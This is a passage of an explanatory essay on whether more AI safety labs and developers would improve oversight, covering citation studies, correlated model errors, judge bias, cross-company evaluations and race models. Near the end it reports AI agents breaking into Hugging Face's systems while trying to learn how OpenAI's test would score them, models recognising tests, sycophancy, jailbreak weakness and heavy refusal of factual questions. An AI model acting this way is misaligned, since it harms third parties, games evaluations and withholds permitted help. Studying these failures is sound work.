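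The US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to lift most of these restrictions for academics, in July 1998 for Cre-lox mice and a year later for Oncomice. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository in Maine, could then supply both kinds under a simple free licence. Knock-out mice, which lack a particular gene, made up most of the comparison group. The University of Utah had patented the method of making them but never enforced the patent, so access to these mice stayed the same throughout.

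Researchers introduce each new mouse in a paper, and others who later use the mouse normally cite that paper. Murray and colleagues collected 432,083 citations of 2,171 such papers up to 2006. The agreements covered 130 of the mice, and the other 2,041 were knock-outs or mice with natural mutations. They used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. If citations of the affected mice rose from 10 to 15 a year while those of similar unaffected mice rose from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of the agreements would be the rise from 12 to 15, or 25 per cent.

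The actual estimate was 30 per cent. It was 22 per cent in the first three years after a two-year adjustment period, and 43 per cent after that. Murray and colleagues also checked whether each citing paper had an author, institution, keyword or journal that had not appeared in earlier citations of that mouse.

| Feature of the citing papers | Change where it was new to the mouse (%) | Change where it was already familiar (%) |
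|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38 | +13 |
| Institution | +27 | +13 |
| Keywords | +26 | −8 |
| Journal | +38 | +20 |

The changes for familiar authors and keywords were too small to distinguish from chance, so most of the growth seems to have come from newcomers and new subjects. However, authors and keywords counted as new if they were new to research on a particular type of mouse. A cancer researcher who switched from a knock-out mouse to an Oncomouse and kept asking the same question would count as a new author and might well add new keywords, without making biology as a whole more varied. Murray and colleagues believe that the licences had driven researchers into different projects, so some of the later work on these mice probably replaced work on something else.

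Only 28 of the affected mice were Cre-lox, so a few popular ones could have swayed the estimate. The estimate also assumes that, without the agreements, citations of the affected mice would have followed the same trend as the others. Murray and colleagues found no sign that the trends had differed before the agreements. However, the lecture results in Aghion's *Économie de la science* (2016) are less clear when each group is allowed its own trend. The immediate gains for new authors and new keywords fell to 12 and 13 per cent and were no longer statistically significant. Both then grew by about 5 per cent a year, but familiar authors and keywords grew almost as fast. The evidence that scientists used the mice more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they used them in more varied ways.

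Murray and colleagues explain the variety by academic freedom. Suppose that a scientist likes the obvious next step in her project with probability α, and that the step succeeds with probability *p* if she takes it. A company can order her to take it, but a university can't, so a university project advances with probability α*p*. Openness lets scientists see one another's projects. If the scientist on one project would rather do something else, a colleague may take over the step, with probability φ. The chance of progress then rises to:

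[α + (1 − α)φ]*p*

With α and φ at 50 per cent and *p* at 40 per cent, the chance rises from 20 to 30 per cent. A company that directs its staff already has a 40 per cent chance, though it must pay them more for their lost freedom and gets less exploration. The theory therefore predicts this benefit mainly for researchers who choose their own work. The data fit that setting, since 97.5 per cent of the citing papers had at least one author at a public institution, but they provide little evidence of what company scientists would do.

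The two agreements had different effects. Academics had found Cre-lox mice very hard to obtain before 1998. Afterwards, citations of these mice more than doubled in basic research journals, while citations in applied journals did not change. The Jackson Laboratory had already been supplying Oncomice in defiance of DuPont, so the 1999 agreement mainly removed the legal risk and DuPont's claim on future products. Citations of Oncomice rose by 57 per cent in applied journals but did not change significantly in basic ones.

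Free access could lead scientists to stop creating new mice because they could no longer control them. Murray and colleagues (2016) found no decline in the creation of new mice in the published version of their study.

### Who invents, and for whom

Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, used software from the US National Library of Medicine to classify 441,504 American medical patents from 1976 to 2010 by whether they focused on the needs of women, men or neither. Koning describes the method in *Too few women get to invent*, an article in The Conversation. Inventions by women were 35 per cent more likely than inventions by men to benefit women's health. The difference persisted within narrow areas such as atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder, so it does not arise only because more women work on breast cancer or pregnancy.

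Koning and colleagues estimate that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12 per cent. The increase is much less than 35 per cent because men would still produce half the inventions. Suppose 10 per cent of men's patents concerned women's health and the rate for women was 35 per cent higher, at 13.5 per cent. An all-male field would then devote 10 per cent of its patents to the subject, and an evenly mixed field 11.75 per cent. Newcomers with distinctly different interests can therefore leave most of a field's priorities unchanged.

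The difference was also smaller in published research, where women's discoveries were 12 per cent more likely than men's to benefit women. Safety researchers mostly produce papers rather than patents, so this figure may be more relevant to them.

An earlier analysis, *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020), compared research areas after adjusting for differences between diseases, technologies and years. Where women's share of inventors was 10 percentage points higher, the share of patents focused on women was 1.2 percentage points higher. Only teams led by women accounted for this difference, and areas with more women in supporting roles did not produce more such patents.

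Inventors were not assigned to research areas at random, and the working paper *Female Inventors and Inventions* describes its results as correlations. Women who already want to work on women's health may move into areas where such inventions are becoming easier or more profitable. The estimate of 6,500 missing inventions also assumes that the women who never became inventors would have chosen similar problems to those who did. The women who succeeded despite the obstacles may have had unusually strong reasons for choosing those problems, in which case the estimate is too high.

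### Crop research and the pests it ignores

Neither study measured what people lose when research neglects them, but there is an estimate for agriculture. According to Harvard University's *Who Benefits from Technological Progress*, roughly half of all private investment in agricultural research takes place in the United States. Much modern crop research is on making plants resistant to particular pests and diseases, which vary greatly between countries.

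In *Inappropriate Technology*, Moscona and Sastry (2022) compared where each pest lives with the patents that deal with it. In figures Moscona (2023) presented, a country's inventors averaged 1.7 patents for each pest present in their country and 0.1 for each absent one. Pests found in the United States had 57.2 patents each worldwide, compared with 11.1 for all others. The contrast was greater for pests that live in only one country, with 42.1 patents for each American pest, 1.9 for each Indian one and 1.0 for each Brazilian one.

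Patent counts overstate the imbalance if companies rarely patent products for poorer markets. Moscona and Sastry therefore also looked at the plant varieties available to farmers and at what those farmers produced. For each crop, they measured how much the pests in one country differ from those in another. Suppose a country's wheat has the same pests as American wheat, but its rice has different pests from American rice. If American wheat varieties spread there and American rice varieties don't, distance from the United States cannot be the reason, because it is the same for both crops.

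Moscona and Sastry found that such a mismatch reduces production and the transfer of plant varieties. In a later version of the paper, they combined these estimates with an economic model and concluded that inappropriate technology explains 15 to 20 per cent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries.

The weakest assumption is that different pests reduce harvests only by making foreign technology less useful. A region where rice has unfamiliar pests may also have worse soil or rainfall for rice, so its harvests would be poor no matter how widely research was spread. The 15 to 20 per cent figure depends on the model as well as the data.

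Even if the figure is right, new laboratories in India might not be the best remedy. Inventors respond to customers as well as to their surroundings, and American companies might study Indian pests if somebody guaranteed them a market. A regional lab would still be better placed to notice a pest, or a problem with a chatbot, that nobody had yet described.

### When sharing less helps

More groups might also stop a field from abandoning a good method too early. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, simulated this in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007). In the model, researchers choose between two methods. Each uses the one she thinks is better, counts how often it succeeds, and shares the result with the colleagues she is connected to. They then update their beliefs using the results they have seen and choose again. An abandoned method produces no further evidence,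 so a community that gives up on the better method never discovers its mistake.

An invented example shows how fewer connections can help. Six researchers know that an old method works half the time. A new one works 60 per cent of the time. Each researcher starts with that estimate, but holds it only as firmly as if she had seen six successes in ten trials. All six try the new method ten times each and are unlucky. They either share all their results or sit in a ring, where each sees only her own results and those of her two neighbours. Researchers 1 and 6 are neighbours.

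| Researcher | Successes in ten trials | Estimate if everyone shares (%) | Estimate in the ring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 45.7 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 45.7 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 45.7 | 55.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 45.7 | 57.5 |

In the ring, for example, Researcher 5 sees 16 successes in 30 trials. Her first estimate was based on six successes in ten trials, so her combined total is 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent.

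If everyone shares results, all six estimates fall below 50 per cent and the group drops the new, better method for good. In the ring, researchers 5 and 6 continue using it. If each then gets the expected six successes in ten, their neighbours, researchers 4 and 1, raise their estimates to 50 per cent after one more round and 51.7 per cent after two. Those neighbours return to the new method, and their results may later lead the others to do the same.

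The ring is slower, however, because good results also take longer to spread. Zollman found a robust trade-off between a community's reliability and its speed.

Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that extreme initial beliefs can also keep a method in use, because stubborn researchers go on testing it after a bad result. A University of Washington lecture on the model discusses stomach ulcers, which doctors mostly blamed on acid for decades, until researchers in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A few stubborn believers in bacteria might have settled the question sooner. But researchers who are both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree.

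Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran such models with different settings and found that sparse communication is an advantage only in a limited range of cases. In the example, with ten trials each, the chance that six fully connected researchers abandon the new method after the first round is about 2.5 per cent. With 100 trials each, it is less than one in a million, so isolation would slow them down with almost no benefit. Sparse communication helps most when the methods are hard to tell apart and evidence is scarce.

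A community can also keep both methods in use without hiding results. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* reviews several ways to do so, including researchers' reluctance to change their habits. A funder could also do this directly. If one had paid researcher 5 to keep testing the new method while everyone shared everything, and the results had been as expected, the whole group would have returned to that method after four more rounds. This supports having several funders with different judgements more than it supports keeping labs apart. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that measures to preserve variety can also delay agreement on a successful theory.

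All these models assume that the shared results are sound. Studies of replication in centralised research communities examine whether closely connected groups repeat one another's errors.

### How much carries over to AI safety

Access to AI models resembles access to mice because outsiders may use a tool in ways its owner never considered, as Betley and colleagues did in their insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o. The difference between the two mouse agreements suggests that different kinds of access may encourage different kinds of research. Publishing a model's weights is like making Cre-lox mice available, and might mainly encourage basic research on how models work. Legal protection for people who already test a model through an API is closer to the Oncomouse agreement, and might do more for applied testing. The comparison between the agreements rests on only 130 affected mice, so this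 is a hypothesis for AI researchers to test.

Cheaper access to AI models would probably achieve less where computing power is the main obstacle. Biologists who received free mice generally had laboratories in which to use them, whereas the typical academic has too few chips to run the largest open-weight models uncompressed. Mice also stay useful for longer than AI models do. The 43 per cent increase in citations appeared only from the fifth year after the agreements, by which time an AI model would be long out of date. A licence for finished models also wouldn't help researchers who need to watch dangerous abilities emerge during training or test a system before its release.

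Researchers could do a similar study of AI models by comparing papers that use a model before and after its developer loosens the terms of access. Papers on models whose terms stayed the same would serve as the comparison group. The main difficulty is that developers choose which models to open. If they open only those they consider safe or unimportant, the comparison will understate what access to the others would have achieved.

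The largest markets attract most of the work on both languages and pests, but neglecting a language may do less harm than neglecting a pest. A language model can apply much of what it learns in English to other languages, while a gene that protects wheat from one fungus may be useless against another. In the joint tests by government institutes, models on average gave only slightly worse answers in other languages than in English, although jailbreaking was an exception. Moscona and Sastry could also measure harvest losses, but nobody has comparable figures for the damage unsafe chatbots do in each country.

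The finding about female-led teams suggests that it matters who chooses a project. If the same is true of countries, hiring Kenyans to label data for a study designed in California would add less variety than paying a Kenyan lab to design its own. This applies mainly to harms that people notice because of where or how they live.

Zollman's model doesn't fit frontier safety research well, because the researchers in it can always tell whether a trial succeeded. If a test for deception finds nothing, the AI may be honest, or it may have recognised the test. Safety researchers could therefore share all their results and still misjudge a method, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake.

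If a dangerous system could arrive within a few years, researchers don't have time to wait for good results to spread slowly around a ring. They would also have little chance to return to a method they had wrongly abandoned. Both considerations favour funding several methods at once and sharing the results quickly. At least for the dangers expected soonest, they also favour giving existing researchers better access now over founding institutions that need years to recruit. Work on Kiswahili or on automated welfare decisions has no such deadline, so a new lab could build its expertise over a decade.

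## Whether more labs give more independent checks

A safety test can miss a real flaw, unlike a trial in Zollman's model, so a second lab helps only if it can notice what the first one missed. Language models from different developers often make the same mistakes. In biomedicine, findings have held up less well when a few scientists produced most of the evidence for them. Outsiders who checked frontier developers' work have learned useful things, but only about what the developers let them see.

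### What a second lab adds

The benefit of having more labs test a model depends heavily on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each lab has a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw. If the labs err independently, two labs will both miss it 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and *n* labs will all miss it with probability 0.3ⁿ.

Now suppose that half the time the labs succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all use the same test. The other half of the time they err independently. The chance that all of them miss the flaw becomes:

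0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3ⁿ

| Labs | All miss the flaw if independent (%) | All miss it if they share blind spots half the time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 16.4 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 15.0 |

If labs share blind spots half the time, the chance that they all miss the flaw cannot fall below 15 per cent, however many labs there are. The second lab still lowers the risk a lot, but the next eight together lower it by only 4.5 percentage points. Making the labs less alike helps more than adding labs. Two labs that shared blind spots only a fifth of the time would both miss the flaw 13.2 per cent of the time.

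The example assumes that somebody acts as soon as one lab reports a problem. But more labs also produce more false alarms. If each lab wrongly reported a flaw in a sound model 5 per cent of the time, five independent labs would produce at least one false alarm 23 per cent of the time, and a developer might start to ignore their reports.

### How alike the mistakes of different models are

It is hard to measure how often safety labs miss the same flaws, because a flaw that every lab misses stays unknown. But researchers have measured how often language models give the same wrong answers. This evidence matters most for labs that use one model to grade or investigate another, and is less relevant to the judgement of the people who run the labs.

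*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measures how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected from random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
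| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42 | 13 |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60 | 33 |

Using models from different companies removed little of this overlap. After adjusting for accuracy and some other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Accuracy mattered much more than company on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers an estimated 13.5 or so points more often than two average ones.

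Some pairs of models gave suspiciously similar answers. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A buyer who chose both models for variety would have gained almost nothing.

Such overlap can leave applicants rejected by every employer, as a simulation of hiring shows. Each employer used a language model to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When the employers used different language models, about 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the shared rejections were not necessarily all mistakes.

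The leaderboard figures have a similar weakness. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models can choose the same one independently, as students can without copying on an exam. An error in the answer key would also make good models look alike, since they would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. The measure includes only questions that both models failed, so it does not show how often the second model caught the first one's mistakes, which is what matters in a check.

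Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer to this. It builds on an older one called error consistency:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of questions, with both right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, they exceed that level by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a score of 0.5. The second model then fails on 55 per cent of the questions the first one gets wrong, compared with 10 per cent if they were independent. The labs that share blind spots half the time would also score 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong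 answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

They applied it to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, but both teams used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so their results are not fully independent. The HELM data are a better second source. All these models date from before mid-2025, and developers have since replaced the best of them.

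Models are biased when they judge other models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41 per cent). The bias extended beyond a company's own models. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the study adjusted for accuracy.

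A judge model that has learned a falsehood will accept answers based on it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, sometimes rejecting their correct answers. A safety lab that grades every model with the same judge may therefore get its least reliable results on the most capable systems, where errors matter most.

### Why different developers make the same mistakes

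Developers train on much of the same public text, so a falsehood that is common online can end up in all their models. They also read the same papers and use similar methods. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models with extra training to follow instructions. An unusual internal design did not clearly prevent the trend in the few models that had one.

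Some developers also train on the output of other companies' models, so their own models learn those models' mistakes. Goel and colleagues tried to limit this problem by comparing only models from different developers, but that doesn't rule out copying between companies. When a regional lab adapts another developer's open-weight model, the two models have even more in common from the start.

Researchers can carry assumptions from one lab to another. Several of Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI. People who learned at the same lab which failures to worry about may still design similar tests after some of them move to another lab.

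Neither study separated the effects of data, methods, copying and staff. To do so, researchers would need to make a model less like the others without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem. It is therefore unclear which kind of new lab would differ most from existing ones. A new lab might train on its own data but still use the standard tests, or run its own tests on a familiar model.

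### Replication in biomedicine

Biologists can check earlier claims against a large set of later experiments, which safety researchers lack. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) studied 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in human tissue. They compared these claims with the results of a programme in which robots tested thousands of substances on different kinds of cells. They counted a claim as replicated if the robots' results went in the same direction.

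Since there are only two directions, about half the claims would match by chance. In fact, 55.6 per cent matched, or 60.4 per cent among effects that were consistent across experimental conditions. By contrast, 93 per cent of the findings published in scientific papers had agreed on the direction of the effect.

Danchev and colleagues then looked at 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and consistent results in the robots' tests. They called a community centralised if a few scientists had written most of the papers on a claim. The odds of replication in the most centralised community were 0.36 times the odds in the least centralised one. A claim with a 75 per cent chance of replicating in the least centralised community would have about a 52 per cent chance in the most centralised one.

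Independence of authors and methods also mattered. The odds of replication were about six times as high for claims whose supporting papers had the most independent authors as for those with the least, and the same was true of methods. These effects overlap because scientists who work together tend to use the same techniques. When Danchev and colleagues analysed all the factors together, centralisation and the number of supporting papers accounted for most of the differences.

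Papers with an author in common contradicted each other 1.1 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for papers by separate teams. A claim with many supporting papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper, even though the agreement among papers with shared authors could make the evidence look stronger.

This is an association, and the causation may be partly reversed. A strong effect that is easy to reproduce could attract many separate teams, while a doubtful one might interest only the people who first reported it. The robots' results were independent of the scientists whose claims they tested, but they came from a single programme with its own errors. Centralisation also has benefits. Danchev and colleagues acknowledge that established teams tend to be more productive, and some large projects couldn't work without central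 coordination.

Their measure counts people rather than institutions, so five labs that share a leading author would look centralised, while two rival groups at one university might not. This suggests that in AI safety, a new organisation adds less as a check if its staff helped write the work it is checking. Using different methods may be as valuable as having different authors.

*Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* found, in a mathematical model of research, that repeated confirmation of a result does not guarantee that scientists are converging on the truth. Similarly, separate safety labs could agree on a wrong result if they all rely on a test that an AI model can recognise.

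### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies compared results before publishing them on the same day in August.

Anthropic and OpenAI had slightly better access to each other's models than an ordinary customer. Both worked through the public API, but each switched off some of the filters that would have blocked the other's tests. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic had to leave out tests that require access to a model's private reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because that model didn't work with Anthropic's tools.

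Anthropic's researchers found that o3 behaved as well as their own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with serious crimes more readily, and every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. In its parallel report, OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were more vulnerable to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions.

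Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed OpenAI's existing priorities, since they identified weaknesses that OpenAI was already working on, such as sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. Such confirmation has some value, but the strongest reason for a second check is to discover something new. Anthropic's tests did include a few subjects that OpenAI had not emphasised, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they had learned about limitations in Anthropic's models from OpenAI's results, and that testing OpenAI's models had helped them improve their own tools.

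The exercise also showed how closely a company's tests follow its own models. Anthropic had designed some of its scenarios around Claude's known faults. OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had written to defeat OpenAI's models, so, as it acknowledged, Claude's good results on them were to be expected. Such tests may overlook weaknesses that only the other company's models have. Anthropic had also built its main test environment for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using the simulated tools in about 6 per cent of transcripts.

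Claude also served as the judge in many of Anthropic's tests. It usually couldn't see which company had made a model, which should prevent open favouritism. But Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that make the same mistakes they do, and this bias can occur even when the judge doesn't know whose answer it is reading. Anthropic's researchers read some of the transcripts, and their worst findings about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 concerned conduct that a person can easily recognise. The finer comparisons between the companies' models are less reliable, and both companies warned against precise rankings.

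Both companies reported that their newer models did better on some of these problems, but neither credited the other's tests with the improvement. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, only weeks after the tests, so OpenAI had probably done most of the work on the model before the tests.

Two companies can arrange such an exchange without building another frontier model, and each has the expertise to understand the other's systems. But they are competitors who may want to avoid retaliation, and cooperation takes a lot of staff time. Bowman and colleagues expect joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They think publishing test materials may be easier to expand, since any outside group could use them. However, more groups would then be using the same tests, with the same blind spots.

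### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Outsiders had closer access in the summer of 2026, after a serious failure. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit AI safety groups, to investigate how the agents had behaved. The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

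Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated together, so METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Redwood Research's report of the same title (2026) are a single check. On the same day, 26 August, OpenAI published its own findings, which drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not try to verify it.

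METR has separately described what outsiders need for a thorough investigation, as The Decoder reported. The investigators had some of it.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had in this case |
|---|---|
| The ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the relevant activity |
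| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Not included, since the agreed scope left out how training had produced the behaviour |

The investigators helped most by questioning the data. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen them and pointed out that the set might be incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they had already seen. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages between agents and concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

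With the larger set, they substantially expanded and revised their account. They estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's test would score them, not to steal the answers. This supports outside checks more strongly than the 2025 exchange does, because the outsiders' questions changed the evidence itself.

The investigators' independence had limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their decisions about the text, though they stood by their findings. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent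 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

The investigators depended on OpenAI for their analysis too. They had too much material to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had been running on that model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A second analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

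A model from another developer would have been a better second reader because it had played no part in the attack. It would probably still have shared some of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors, and OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's system. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers could have avoided this disclosure, but it would have been less capable.

A third organisation working on the same terms would probably have achieved less, because it would have read the same transcripts with the same model and faced the same restrictions on what it could publish. A team that could run the deactivated research model might have discovered whether the agents would behave the same way in other circumstances, a question the investigators had to leave open.

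## Whether more frontier developers would make safety worse

Unlike an outside investigator, a new frontier developer would compete with the developers it checks, and competitors have a reason to spend less on safety. In most economic models of the AI race, more developers mean more danger, though the size of the effect depends heavily on how close the newcomer gets to the lead. Rivalry has led real companies to drop one safeguard but also to copy others, so their behaviour supports both sides.

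### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

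A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking. At μ = 1, a team can make up for any disadvantage by dropping all its precautions. At μ = 10, the gap between two teams is usually too wide for that.

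The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

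*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 1/2, and five would each choose 1/5. Teams take less care when there are more of them because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

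| μ | Enmity | What each team knows | Two teams (%) | Five teams (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nothing | 50 | 80 |
| 1 | 1 | Its own capability | 67 | 83 |
| 1 | 1 | Everyone's capability | 67 | 83 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Its own capability | 56 | 72 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 42 | 67 |
| 10 | 1 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | Its own capability | 1.3 | 0.5 |
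| 10 | 1 | Everyone's capability | 9.7 | 21.9 |

Risk falls when teams are less hostile to one another, but it tends to rise when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risks to compete, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to skimp on safety to stay ahead.

Adding teams lowers the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. In the table's example, with μ at 10, each of two teams takes risks only if its capability is below 2, and both fall below that 4 per cent of the time. With five teams, each takes risks if its capability is below 5, but all five fall below that only 3.1 per cent of the time. The best of five teams is probably capable enough that it doesn't need to take risks.

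Real developers can see their rivals' released models but not the unreleased ones, so their knowledge falls somewhere between the last two kinds. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the better performer of two countries does not always win. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. The case against openness therefore depends partly on how likely a small lead is to decide the race.

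In the model, when every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second-place team, so a newcomer in third place has no effect. Extra teams raise the average risk because the model gives each team the same chance of landing near the top. A new national lab that started years behind would have much less effect, at least until it caught up, as its supporters hope it will.

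A lab far behind the leaders could still cause a disaster, although in the model only the winner can. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's conduct matters more. There is also some experimental evidence that falling behind leads people to choose unsafe development over safe development (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). The experiment varied the level of risk, not the number of competitors, and its participants were not running AI companies.

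### How much one more developer matters

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to quantify a similar race, which runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. Getting there early improves a lab's chance of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

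A lab will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces the accumulated danger by at least:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much value is lost by waiting a month), κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's figures, the threshold is 5.0 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Under a single rule chosen to maximise their combined value, all the labs would accept the delay for a reduction of as little as 0.25 per cent.

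| Labs | Compute spent on capability (%) | Length of the period (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three, racing | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four or five, racing | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would race at the speed in that example. For the table, Gan also assumed that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. When Gan instead had each lab add its own danger, labs sometimes slowed down as their number grew, but the total risk still rose with each addition from one lab to five.

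*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reached the same conclusion for an industry that divides a fixed pool of resources. With more firms, they shift resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by another firm would harm them anyway. Below that number, giving each firm more resources makes the race safer, since firms spend some of them on safety.

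In both Gan's results and the original race model, the first few competitors add most of the risk. With μ and *e* at 1 and no information, a third team raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent, while a sixth raises it from 80 to 83. The industry already has five fairly evenly matched American developers and several strong Chinese ones. One more would add little risk in these models, but only because the risk is already so high. The same figures support merging existing developers more strongly than keeping out a new one.

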